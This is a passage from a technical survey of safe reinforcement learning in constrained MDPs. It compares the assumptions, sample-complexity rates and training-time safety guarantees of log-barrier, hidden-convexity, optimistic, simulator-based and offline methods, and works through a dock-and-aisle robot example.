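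Appendix B.1 of the log-barrier paper instead starts from plain MFCQ on the boundary and uses compactness to obtain a common $\ell$. The proof has a gap where two constraints meet, because it requires the inactive constraints to stay a fixed distance from zero along the boundary, and they do not near a corner. The conclusion still holds when the whole feasible parameter set is compact. If it did not, there would be feasible points ever closer to the boundary whose best common slopes shrank to zero. A subsequence of these points would converge to a boundary point, and by continuity MFCQ would fail there.

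That argument shows that $\ell$ is positive but doesn't give its size, which the user needs to choose $n$. The Slater derivation gives a number, but it requires a policy class rich enough to follow the direction. Neither solves the problem that softmax has an unbounded parameter space. Restricting the parameters would make the space compact, but the algorithm has no projection step to keep the iterates inside it.

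### Hidden convexity

Later work avoids constraint qualifications by using the map from policies to visitation distributions in the proof. *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and colleagues, 2025) studies problems that become convex after a change of variables $u=c(x)$. The algorithm works with values and gradients in the original variables, so it does not need to compute $c$, which in a CMDP would require the transition probabilities.

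They assume that the same map makes both the objective and the constraint convex, and that it is invertible with

$$\|c(x)-c(y)\|\ge\mu_c\|x-y\|$$

for some $\mu_c>0$ and all $x,y$. Two clearly different policies must therefore have clearly different visitation distributions. They also assume bounded gradients and weak convexity, which means that adding a fixed quadratic makes each function convex.

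The first method solves a sequence of easier problems, each with a quadratic penalty on moving far from the current point. Solving these problems quickly requires each one to have a strictly feasible point, which is Slater's condition. Moving a small share $\alpha$ towards the solution in the transformed space changes the values in proportion to $\alpha$, while the penalty grows only with $\alpha^2$ because the inverse map cannot stretch distances by more than $1/\mu_c$. With a suitable shift of the constraint, the proof can therefore construct a strictly feasible point for every subproblem, even if the original problem has none.

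The drawback is the condition on $c$, which must hold across the whole policy class and again concerns exploration. If every run starts in the dock, two policies that never leave it but act differently in the aisle have the same visitation distribution, so no $\mu_c>0$ exists. Fatkhullin and colleagues note that $\mu_c$ can be estimated under mild assumptions on the starting distribution, and they relax invertibility to a local version. The local version does not help here, because policies of this kind can be arbitrarily close together.

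The number of evaluations is of order $1/\varepsilon^3$ for non-smooth problems. For smooth problems it is of order $1/\varepsilon$ if the optimal value is known, and otherwise $1/\varepsilon$ times a bound on the optimal multiplier. These rates count exact evaluations of values and gradients, which a reinforcement learner has to estimate from trajectories, so they can't be compared directly with the much larger $1/\varepsilon^6$.

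The iterates need not be feasible either. The result guarantees that the final point is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value and violates the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. This is relaxed feasibility for the last iterate, so it replaces the constraint qualification but not the safe-exploration theorem.

Fatkhullin and colleagues also show that the same map has to make both the objective and the constraint convex. If each needs a different map, the problem is NP-hard, even though a small gradient of either function implies that its value is nearly optimal. Proving this property separately for reward and cost is therefore not enough. A CMDP avoids this difficulty because all its values are linear in the same variable, the visitation distribution.

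### Staying safe without a barrier

A barrier keeps the learner away from the boundary even when the best policy lies on it. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, let the policy approach the boundary but restrict the direction of each update. Written for constraints of the form $V_i\ge0$, the learner picks the direction $u$ closest to $\nabla V_0$ that satisfies

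$$\langle\nabla V_i,u\rangle\ \ge\ -\alpha V_i+\frac\beta2\|u\|^2$$

for every constraint. A policy with plenty of slack may use some of it up. On the boundary, where $V_i=0$, any movement has to point back inside. If $M$ bounds the curvature, a step of size $h$ leads to a constraint value of at least

$$(1-h\alpha)V_i+\frac h2(\beta-Mh)\|u\|^2,$$

which is never negative if the current policy is safe, $h\le1/\alpha$ and $h\le\beta/M$.

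When the values and gradients are estimated, this expression is the room for error. Mestres and colleagues calculate how many episodes are enough for a safe policy to lead to another safe one, with any probability the user chooses. They can reuse episodes from earlier policies, and a slightly unsafe policy can recover. But as a run converges to a solution on the boundary, $V_i$, $u$ and the room for error all tend to zero, so guaranteeing safety through this inequality requires ever larger batches.

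The assumptions again cover the whole policy class. MFCQ must hold at every feasible parameter, and the gradients of the active constraints in the direction-finding problem must keep a constant rank nearby. At every infeasible parameter, that problem must have a strictly feasible direction and satisfy the same rank condition. Under these assumptions, the iterates converge almost surely to points that satisfy the first-order (KKT) conditions for a constrained optimum. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that differentiable KKT points are globally optimal under hidden convexity, but robust safe gradient flow does not assume hidden convexity.

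### Safe mixtures from a simulator

If one policy is safe in every task the learner might face, the learner can stay safe by mixing that policy with others. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) divide learning into a simulated phase, where violations do no harm, and a test phase on a real task whose details are unknown. They assume a simultaneous Slater's condition, in which one policy satisfies the constraint with margin $\xi$ in all possible tasks.

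In simulation, the learner finds such a policy and a set of near-optimal candidate policies that covers most tasks. (The algorithm starts by sampling $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$ tasks, about 3,600 for $\delta=0.05$.) On the real task, the learner runs mixtures of the safe policy and the candidates, and adjusts the weights as it learns which candidates suit the task.

Mixing two policies traces a straight line in visitation space, so the Slater derivation applies exactly, however the policies are parameterised. If the safe policy has margin $\xi$ and a candidate might violate the constraint by up to $v$, the mixture is safe as long as the candidate's weight is at most $\xi/(\xi+v)$. For a margin of 0.5 and a possible violation of 8, the maximum weight is about 6 per cent.

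The guarantee places no condition on the iterates or on a policy class. The method needs on the order of $\mathcal C(\mathcal D)/\varepsilon^2$ samples from the real task, where $\mathcal C(\mathcal D)$ measures how varied the tasks are, and a matching lower bound shows that this rate cannot be improved. Comparing this with the log barrier's $1/\varepsilon^6$ leaves out all the simulated data.

The safety guarantee also covers only the mixture as a whole, while each episode runs a single policy drawn from it. In the example, the mixture is feasible, but about one episode in seventeen would run a policy that exceeds the limit by 8.

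### Safe policies for every plausible model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous states and actions. The next state is $f^*(x,a)$ plus Gaussian noise, and the learner starts with a prior model of the unknown function $f^*$. The method requires a known bound $B$ on the model's error, measured in a norm that also limits how irregular the error can be. At least one policy must be safe with a margin under every function the prior allows.

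The learner draws $M$ functions from its model and looks for a policy that satisfies a tightened constraint under all of them. If one of the functions is close enough to $f^*$, the policy is safe in reality. A further constraint requires each policy to collect enough information about uncertain states, so the algorithm enforces the exploration that other theorems would have to assume. If the best-looking policy is already informative enough, it may run unchanged.

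These assumptions concern the task and the prior, not the policies visited, and yield safety in every episode with high probability and a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. But a finite guarantee can still ask for an enormous number of models. The theorem requires

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required closeness $\zeta$ shrinks. With $B=2$, $\phi(\zeta)=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, one state variable takes about 440 models, and four take 1.5 billion.

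Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative and report that far fewer samples kept their policies safe in practice. They also ran a version with neural-network ensembles on larger control problems and tested the approach on a physical robot. The theorem covers Gaussian-process models, so the evidence for the ensembles is empirical.

| Method | Needed at the start | Conditions on policies | Safety during training |
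|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | A known safe policy | Class-wide | All iterates, with high probability |
| Hidden-convexity methods | No safe policy | Class-wide | None |
| Robust safe gradient flow | A safe or nearly safe policy | Class-wide | Each update, with a chosen probability |
| Meta-learning | A simulator and one policy safe in all tasks | None on the iterates | All test-phase mixtures, with high probability |
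| Sampling-based | A prior with a known error bound and one policy safe throughout it | None on the iterates | All episodes in expectation, with high probability |

### From safe policies to safe trajectories

In every row a safe policy is one whose expected cost is within a limit, so a single trajectory may still go wrong. Mestres and colleagues describe a way to close this gap. Charge a cost of 1 for each step outside a safe set of states, and require the expected discounted cost over $T$ steps to be at most $\gamma^T\delta$. Every step in that period has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$, so the probability of ever leaving the set is at most $\delta$. (The formula in the paper adds this allowance to the cost where it should subtract it, which would make the constraint impossible to satisfy.)

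The new constraint has a very small Slater margin. Even a policy that never leaves the safe set satisfies it by only $\gamma^T\delta$, which is $1.3\times10^{-6}$ for $\gamma=0.9$, $T=100$ and $\delta=0.05$. In the log-barrier analysis, reducing the constraint value from 0.5 to $1.3\times10^{-6}$ multiplies the number of trajectories per update by about $2\times10^{22}$.

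## Guarantees with no condition on the visited policies

A theorem can omit conditions on the policy iterates if something else makes the data informative. With a simulator, the learner can sample every state-action pair directly. An optimistic algorithm favors the pairs with the most uncertain estimates. An offline algorithm relies on logs that do not change during training.

### Sampling every state-action pair

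The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues handles the constraint $V_c\ge b$, where $c$ is a constraint reward between 0 and 1. The learner draws $N$ next states from the simulator for each state-action pair and builds a model from the observed frequencies. It then runs the simple Lagrangian algorithm described earlier on this model, finding an optimal policy for each multiplier, except that it rounds every multiplier to the nearest point on a fixed grid. It outputs the mixture of all the policies.

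The proof must account for these policies depending on the same samples as the model. An error bound for one fixed policy does not cover a policy that the learner chose because its estimated performance under the model was good. A bound that holds for all policies simultaneously would introduce an extra factor of $S$. The grid avoids this factor because the learner can compute only one policy per grid point, with a small random perturbation of the rewards to break ties. The number of grid points enters the bound only through a logarithm. The iterates may explore poorly without affecting the data.

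For relaxed feasibility, the learner loosens the constraint by $3\varepsilon/8$. Every policy that satisfies the original constraint then satisfies the loosened one by at least that much. This limits the optimal multiplier to the order of $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$, however small the Slater margin is. Estimating the relevant values to within about $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples per state-action pair, the same as in a problem without constraints.

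Strict feasibility requires a safety buffer, $V_c\ge b+\Delta$. Like the buffer of Bai and colleagues, it costs up to about $\Delta/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$ in reward, where $\zeta$ is the Slater margin. To keep this below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs $\Delta$ of order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and it has to estimate the constraint value to that accuracy:

$$N\approx\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}\approx\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

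Strict feasibility thus requires $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$ times as many samples as relaxed feasibility. Rescaling the constraint rewards to between 0 and 1 halves the robot's margin from 10 to 5, so the ratio is 4 for $\gamma=0.9$. In the variant, the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the ratio is 1,600.

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this cost in the worst case. They construct $SA+1$ nearly identical CMDPs that differ only in the probability of staying in one state after one action. The constraint rewards are such that this small difference decides how often a safe policy can take that action. An algorithm that achieves strict feasibility in all of these problems has to tell them apart, which takes on the order of

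$$\frac{SA\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Since a simulator can imitate weaker forms of data access, a learner without one cannot do better on these problems.

The algorithm takes $\zeta$ as an input, but the learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 from on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ further samples. For the robot variant with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this estimate requires 64,000 samples, compared with 640 million for the main task. Both numbers leave out constants and logarithms, which are large here. For relaxed feasibility with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the rate gives 100,000 samples per pair for the original robot, but including the constants in the proof raises this to about 26 billion. The learner also has to solve about 260 billion planning problems inside the model, although many are repeats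 because the grid has fewer than a billion points.

### Several constraints and average reward

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the model-based approach to $d>1$ constraints, for both relaxed and strict feasibility. In the grid argument, $d$ multipliers with $g$ grid points each give a grid of $g^d$ points. The number of samples needed to cover the whole grid scales with the logarithm of its size, $d\log g$, so it grows by a factor of only about $d$. The computation can grow much faster if the learner has to visit a large part of the grid.

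Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, use a simulator for problems without discounting. They turn the average-reward problem into a discounted one with $\gamma$ close to 1. Two constants determine how close it has to be. The transient time $B$ bounds the expected number of steps before a policy enters a set of states that it will keep revisiting. The bias span $H$ bounds how much total reward or constraint reward a good starting state can gain over a bad one, after subtracting the long-run average from each step. The numbers of samples are of order

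$$\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{(relaxed)},\qquad \frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\quad\text{(strict)}.$$

This result does not require the ergodicity assumption that ruled out the two-state robot earlier, so it applies even though the robot's shuttle policy never mixes. Under every deterministic policy, the robot settles into its final pattern after at most one step, so $B=1$. The bias span is also 1, because a worse starting state adds at most one step in the wrong place.

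The result does, however, place conditions on all deterministic policies. The user has to supply $B$ and $H$, which must hold for every such policy. Another condition limits the variability of discounted values under each policy. The robot meets this last condition trivially because its transitions are deterministic, but a user with an unknown random environment cannot check it.

The lower bounds are also less complete than in the discounted case. For strict feasibility, Wei and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of $SAH/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples in the worst case. The corresponding bound with $B$ covers only algorithms that sample all pairs equally often. Sampling some pairs more often than others might therefore improve on the rate when $B$ is much larger than $H$.

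The output is again a mixture, but the learner draws from it only once. A robot that draws the stay-out policy remains among people forever, even if the mixture as a whole meets the limit.

### Why optimism does not need an exploration assumption

Most robots cannot start from an arbitrary state, so an online learner needs another way to get informative data. An optimistic learner counts its visits to each state-action pair and plans as if the uncertain pairs were as good as the data allow. The analysis relies on a bound that holds for every pattern of visits.

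After $n$ visits to a pair, the estimate of what happens there has an error of about $1/\sqrt n$. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of visits to a pair in $T$ steps. The errors that the learner encounters add up to at most

$$\sum_{s,a}\sum_{n=1}^{N(s,a)}\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\ \le\ \sum_{s,a}2\sqrt{N(s,a)}\ \le\ 2\sqrt{SA\,T}.$$

The first inequality follows from comparing a sum with an integral. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the visits add up to $T$.

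For $SA=40$ and $T=10^6$, the total is at most $2\sqrt{4\times10^7}\approx12{,}650$, or 0.013 per step, for any sequence of policies. A learner that visits each pair 25,000 times comes close to this maximum. A learner that tries 39 of the pairs once each and spends every other step on the 40th has a total of about 2,040.

The second learner's low total shows that accurate predictions are not enough. It has learned almost nothing about 39 pairs, but it rarely has to predict what happens there. A robot that never leaves its dock would also have a low total while learning little about its surroundings, and it would earn no reward.

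Optimism closes this gap. Let $\tilde V$ be the value of a policy in the optimistic model. With high probability, the model does not undervalue the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and the learner picks the policy $\pi_k$ with the highest optimistic value. Therefore

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_k)\ \le\ \tilde V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_k)\ \le\ \tilde V(\pi_k)-V(\pi_k).$$

The right-hand side is the model's error about the policy the learner runs, so only the pairs this policy visits contribute to it. This argument needs no mismatch ratio, unlike the policy-gradient proofs. If $\pi_k$ is far from optimal, running it must take the learner to poorly estimated pairs, and the counting bound limits how often that can happen.

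In a CMDP, the learner overestimates rewards and underestimates costs, so the optimal policy still looks feasible in the model and the chain of inequalities holds as before. An unsafe policy can look feasible too, but the same count limits the total excess cost, because the learner can only be wrong about the cost of state-action pairs it has rarely visited.

The argument requires a table of counts, so it is useless for very large state spaces. The average error per step is at most $2\sqrt{SA/T}$, a bound that falls below 1 only after $4SA$ steps. For a robot that distinguishes a billion camera images and has ten actions, that is 40 billion steps.

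### Near-optimal rates for online CMDPs

Liu, Li and Yang's 2026 paper, introduced in the first section, applies this approach to CMDPs with episodes of $H$ steps. The transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so the learner keeps a separate count for each of the $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step.

A simple version of the counting argument multiplies each error by $H$, the highest possible value of the next state, which gives a total shortfall of order $\sqrt{SAH^4K}$ over $K$ episodes. Liu and colleagues remove one factor of $H$ from under the root by making the bonus depend on the variance of the next state's value. Over an episode, these variances sum to the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$, whereas bounding each step separately would give $H^3$.

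Earlier methods for CMDPs also had an extra factor of $S$ under the root, because they bounded the error in all next-state probabilities at once. Researchers had removed this factor in problems without constraints, but one of their arguments requires the optimal policy to be optimal from every state and at every step, whereas in a CMDP it need only be optimal from the start.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using multipliers. For a fixed multiplier, the problem has no constraint, so the learner can solve it backwards from the last step. This means the values after step $h$ do not depend on the estimated transitions at step $h$. The multipliers lie on a grid, as in the simulator setting. The learner updates its model only when visits to some combination have doubled, which keeps the number of possible models manageable. In each episode it runs a mixture of the policies from its planning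 rounds, and at the end it returns a mixture over all episodes.

The numbers of episodes are of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{(relaxed)},\qquad\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\quad\text{(strict)}.$$

For $S=20$, $A=2$, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.5$, the two rates give 4 million and 1.6 billion episodes. The relaxed rate matches the known lower bound for unconstrained problems, so in this sense the constraint makes learning no harder.

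Liu and colleagues claim a matching lower bound for strict feasibility. They take it from the simulator setting, arguing that a simulator can imitate an online learner. But imitating one episode takes $H$ samples, so a lower bound of order $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples implies only $SAH^4/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes. The missing factor of $H$ is plausible, since the learner has to estimate separate transitions for every step, but the imitation argument does not prove it.

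The returned policy has zero violation in the strict setting, but the policies that the learner runs may not. The theorem bounds the sum of excess costs after subtracting the slack from safer episodes. Without constants, logarithms and planning errors, its bound after $k$ episodes is

$$\sqrt{SAH^3k}-\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}\,k.$$

In the example, the total permitted excess rises to 4 million after 1.6 billion episodes and returns to zero only after 6.4 billion. At the peak, the average is 0.0025 per episode, but the excess in individual episodes can be much larger.

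The bonus makes the early part of training particularly uninformative. One of its terms is about $60H\log(1/\delta')/n$, where $n$ counts the visits in the latest batch and $\delta'$ is a very small failure probability. In the example, with 100,000 episodes and an overall failure probability of 0.05, the logarithm is about 40, so this term alone exceeds $H$ until a combination has about 2,400 visits. If the learner divided its time equally, each combination would have 2,500 visits by the end of the run.

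Planning also takes a lot of computation. In the relaxed setting, each episode takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^4$ planning rounds, or $10^8$ here. The learner can reuse its policy until the model changes, but this happens about 9,000 times in 4 million episodes, so the learner still has to solve nearly a trillion planning problems.

### Starting from a known safe policy

A learner can avoid violations in training by being optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. It runs a new policy only if the policy meets the limit even when its cost is overestimated. At first, no new policy passes this test, so the learner needs a policy it already knows is safe.

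Liu, Zhou and colleagues' 2021 paper, introduced in the first section, takes this approach. So does DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), which Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues published in 2022. Both assume that the learner knows the safe policy and its expected cost.

Safe mixtures, as in the meta-learning method, let such a learner get beyond the safe policy, which on its own provides no data about anything else. If the safe policy has a margin of 0.5 and the overestimated cost of an optimal policy exceeds the limit by 9.5, the learner may run the optimal policy in 5 per cent of episodes. Data from those episodes reduce the overestimate, and once the estimated cost exceeds the limit by only 0.5, the learner may run the optimal policy in 50 per cent of episodes.

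This slow start raises the cost. Liu and colleagues give DOPE's regret, which is its total reward shortfall over $K$ episodes, as

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S^2AH^6K}}{b-c^0}\right),$$

where $b$ is the cost limit and $c^0$ the cost of the known policy. With a margin of 0.5 in the example, bringing the average shortfall down to 0.1 takes about $3.2\times10^{11}$ episodes, 200 times as many as the strict bound for the 2026 algorithm. Part of the difference comes from a looser analysis, which contains the extra factor of $S$. In return, DOPE's violation is zero even when every episode counts separately, according to the comparison that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, provide.

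The learner must have a safe policy, know its cost and be able to restart after each episode. None of these conditions concerns the policies visited in training. Unlike the log barrier, this method needs no constraint qualification or Fisher condition, but it has to keep a table of all states and actions.

### Fixed datasets

Learning from logs removes the risk of violations during training because the learner never acts. The theorems differ in which behaviour the logs must cover.

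Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the logged data at state-action pair $(s,a)$. A strong assumption requires $d_\pi(s,a)\le C\mu(s,a)$ at every pair for all policies $\pi$. A much weaker assumption requires this bound only for one optimal policy $\pi^*$, with a constant $C^*$. Chen, Zhang and Wen use the weaker assumption in their 2022 paper on off-policy learning in CMDPs.

For the robot, suppose that the logs have the following shares.

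| State and action | Share of logs | Share under an optimal safe policy | Largest share under any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, stay | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| Dock, leave | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Aisle, stay | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Aisle, leave | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The optimal policy here leaves the dock at once and returns from the aisle with probability 8/9. Dividing its shares by those of the logs gives $C^*=5$. Covering all policies requires $C=45$, because the stay-out policy spends 90 per cent of its time on an action that makes up only 2 per cent of the logs. This is an odd requirement for safety-critical data because it includes unsafe policies. Reducing $C$ would require collecting more data from a robot that lingers among people.

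A learner can rely on the weaker condition if it is pessimistic about rewards. Let $\underline V$ be a lower estimate of a policy's value, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower estimate. Then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V(\pi^*)-\underline V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V(\pi^*)-\underline V(\pi^*).$$

The right-hand side depends only on how well the logs cover $\pi^*$. Gaps elsewhere don't weaken the guarantee, because the learner gives low estimates to policies it cannot evaluate.

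The constraint complicates this argument because, if the learner also overestimates costs, an optimal policy on the constraint boundary appears infeasible. Mixing that policy with a strictly safe one restores feasibility, but the logs must then cover the safe policy too. The robot's logs easily meet this requirement, since 70 per cent of the data come from staying in the dock.

Covering a single policy can require far fewer pairs, since some optimal policy uses at most $S+m$ of them. With 1,000 states, ten actions and one constraint, the logs need to cover at most 1,001 of the 10,000 pairs for this policy. But these pairs depend on the unknown transitions, so the user cannot verify the condition from the logs alone. If the logs lack an essential pair, more computation cannot compensate for the missing data.

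### Linear and low-rank problems

Tables of states and actions become unnecessary if the transitions have a suitable structure. In a linear CMDP, the learner knows a vector of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ for every pair, and the transition probabilities satisfy

$$P(s'|s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu(s')\rangle$$

for some unknown $\mu$. Data from one pair then provide information about all pairs with similar features.

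The counting argument carries over, with directions in feature space taking the place of pairs. If $\|\phi\|\le1$ and $\Lambda_t$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over earlier steps, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big\{1,\sqrt{\phi_t^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi_t}\Big\}\ \le\ \sqrt{2dT\ln(1+T/d)}.$$

For $d=40$ and $T=10^6$, the bound is about 28,500, roughly twice the figure for a table with 40 state-action pairs. The number of states does not appear in the bound. The full regret bound also contains a confidence factor that grows with $d$. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, one method for linear CMDPs has regret and constraint violation of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3K}$.

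*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) applies the simulator approach to the linear setting. It covers both relaxed and strict feasibility and again measures difficulty by the Slater margin.

This setting assumes the features are known. Zhou and colleagues study low-rank CMDPs, which have the same structure but unknown features. Their learner is given a finite set of candidate features, which must include the true ones, and selects those that best explain the observed transitions. To get varied data, it takes extra random actions with probability $k^{-p}$ in round $k$.

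With exponent $p$, the regret of the policies that the algorithm returns is of order $K^{1/2+p}$, which is lowest at $p=0$, when the extra actions are always random. Counting these actions in the regret adds a term of order $K^{1-p}$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. At $p=1/4$ both terms are of order $K^{3/4}$. Bringing the average shortfall and violation below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for the returned policies, with $p=0$, and $1/\varepsilon^4$ for the policies with random actions, with $p=1/4$. If slack from safe rounds cannot offset violations in others, a second algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ rounds for the policies with random actions.

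To sample a state during these rounds, the learner restarts and follows its policy for a random number of steps, which brings the expected total to 13 steps per round for $\gamma=0.9$. The violation bounds exclude most of these steps. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode.

### The final policy in structured problems

The optimistic methods above return mixtures or bound averages, so they allow the same error cancellation as primal-dual learning. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller and colleagues) combines optimism with regularisation to obtain a last-iterate guarantee for tabular problems, but the number of episodes is of order $1/\varepsilon^{14}$. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^6$ and extends the approach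 to linear CMDPs and more general function classes. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the new bound is 100 million times smaller than the old one, but still 10,000 times larger than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound for the averaged guarantee.

The method uses the entropy and quadratic terms of RPG-PD to damp the oscillation. At each update, the learner computes optimistic estimates of the current policy's values and relies on them for exploration, instead of on an assumption about the policy. It can use a fresh batch of episodes each time or add one new episode to all the earlier data. In a small experiment on an artificial linear CMDP, the regularised version settled while the unregularised version kept oscillating.

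The general theorem makes two assumptions about the iterates. The first is that the value estimates are optimistic, sufficiently accurate and bounded at every update. This is a requirement on the estimation method, and a suitable bonus can guarantee it whatever policies the run produces. In a tabular problem, the counting argument then limits the total error.

The second assumption limits the error from storing the policy in a fixed number of parameters. An exact update adds the latest value estimates to the policy's parameters, and after many updates the result may not fit. Tran and colleagues therefore fit a log-linear policy to each update and assume the fitting error never exceeds some $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$. They reduce this error by fitting only the differences between actions, because a softmax policy depends only on these differences. The error is zero with one parameter per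 state-action pair at each step of the episode. With fewer parameters, it depends on the value estimates that arise during training, so this assumption is also algorithm-dependent.

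## What the assumptions do to a stated convergence rate

The exponent in a rate describes how complexity grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks only if the multiplier in front stays fixed. That multiplier often depends on how well the policies explore, and the policies change with $\varepsilon$. Suppose a theorem gives a complexity of order $c^{-j}\varepsilon^{-a}$, where $c$ is an exploration constant, and a learner can reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ only with $c$ proportional to $\varepsilon^k$. The complexity is then of order $\varepsilon^{-(a+jk)}$, but treating $c$ as fixed gives the exponent $a$.

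### When exploration shrinks with the error

The Q-learning-type bound that Ju and Lan cite, $\lambda^{-\bar b}\varepsilon^{-2}$, is such a case. If the learner keeps the smallest action probability $\lambda$ at $\varepsilon/|\mathcal A|$ by acting at random a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time ($\varepsilon$-greedy exploration), the cost becomes

$$|\mathcal A|^{\bar b}\,\varepsilon^{-(2+\bar b)}.$$

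For $\bar b=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor $\varepsilon^{-2}$ is 100 and $\varepsilon^{-7}$ is 10 million. With two actions, $|\mathcal A|^{\bar b}$ is 32, and multiplying it by $\varepsilon^{-7}$ gives 320 million. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this product by 128, but multiplies $\varepsilon^{-2}$ by only 4.

Even this is optimistic for the robot. Without the safety constraint, a robot that explores a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time earns at most $9(1-\varepsilon/2)$, so exploring 10 per cent of the time lowers its value by 0.45. To lose no more than 0.1, it can explore only 2.2 per cent of the time, which makes $\lambda=1/90$ and gives a figure of about $5.9\times10^{11}$ in the bound. Exploring 4.5 times less often increases the bound by a factor of about 1,800, because the bound grows with the inverse fifth power of the exploration rate.

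The exploration rate has to shrink here because the learner returns the same policy it explores with. Ju and Lan report that adding random actions directly to a policy-gradient method gives a rate of $1/\varepsilon^4$, and that timing them carefully restores $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The target accuracy $\varepsilon$ can also affect the rate through a condition instead of a multiplier. In RPG-PD, for example, the limit on estimation errors depends on $\varepsilon$. Ni and Kamgarpour include the samples needed to meet that limit in the $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ they list for the method.

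### The Fisher constant near a deterministic policy

The log-barrier theorem has a stated rate of $1/\varepsilon^6$. In its Corollary 4.13, Ni and Kamgarpour give a sample bound proportional to $\mu_F^{-1}\varepsilon^{-6}$, where $\mu_F$ is the Fisher constant. But $\varepsilon$ is a setting in this corollary, and the shortfall it guarantees includes a term of order $\varepsilon/\mu_F$. To bring that term down to a target $\bar\varepsilon$, the user has to set $\varepsilon=\mu_F\bar\varepsilon$, which gives a cost of order

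$$\frac{1}{\mu_F^{7}\,\bar\varepsilon^{\,6}}.$$

The Fisher constant therefore enters to the seventh power. At $\mu_F=0.01$ it multiplies the bound by $10^{14}$, not by 100.

The next step is an illustration, not a published result. It asks what happens if the policy iterates have to approach a deterministic policy. Suppose that in state $s$ the optimal policy always takes one action, and every other action has an advantage of $-g$ or lower. Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy gives to the optimal action. By the performance difference lemma, a policy with shortfall $\bar\varepsilon$ must satisfy $d(s)(1-p)\,g\le(1-\gamma)\bar\varepsilon$. Combining this with the earlier bound on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue gives

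$$\mu_F\ \le\ \frac{|\mathcal A|}{|\mathcal A|-1}\cdot\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\bar\varepsilon}{g}.$$

The Fisher constant therefore shrinks at least in proportion to the target. For the robot without its constraint, $g=0.9$ in the aisle and the bound is $0.22\,\bar\varepsilon$.

Substituting $\mu_F=\kappa\bar\varepsilon$ into the bound gives $\kappa^{-7}\bar\varepsilon^{-13}$. Ignoring logarithms, the exponent of $1/\bar\varepsilon$ rises from 6 to about 13. At $\bar\varepsilon=0.1$, this increases the bound from $10^6$ to $10^{13}$, and $\kappa=0.22$ multiplies it by about another 37,000.

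A safety constraint does not generally prevent this. For a safe policy, the same argument applies to the Lagrangian $V_0+\lambda^*V_1$, because the policy's shortfall on the Lagrangian is never larger than its shortfall in reward. An optimal policy for a problem with one constraint and a thousand states may be deterministic in 999 of them.

The substitution is not justified if good policies can stay random, as they can for the constrained robot. At the multiplier $\lambda^*=1/2$ all policies tie, so $g=0$ and the inequality imposes no limit. A robot that leaves the dock with probability 5/9 and the aisle with probability 4/9 is exactly optimal, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.247. The substitution also fails for Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance, which never become deterministic.

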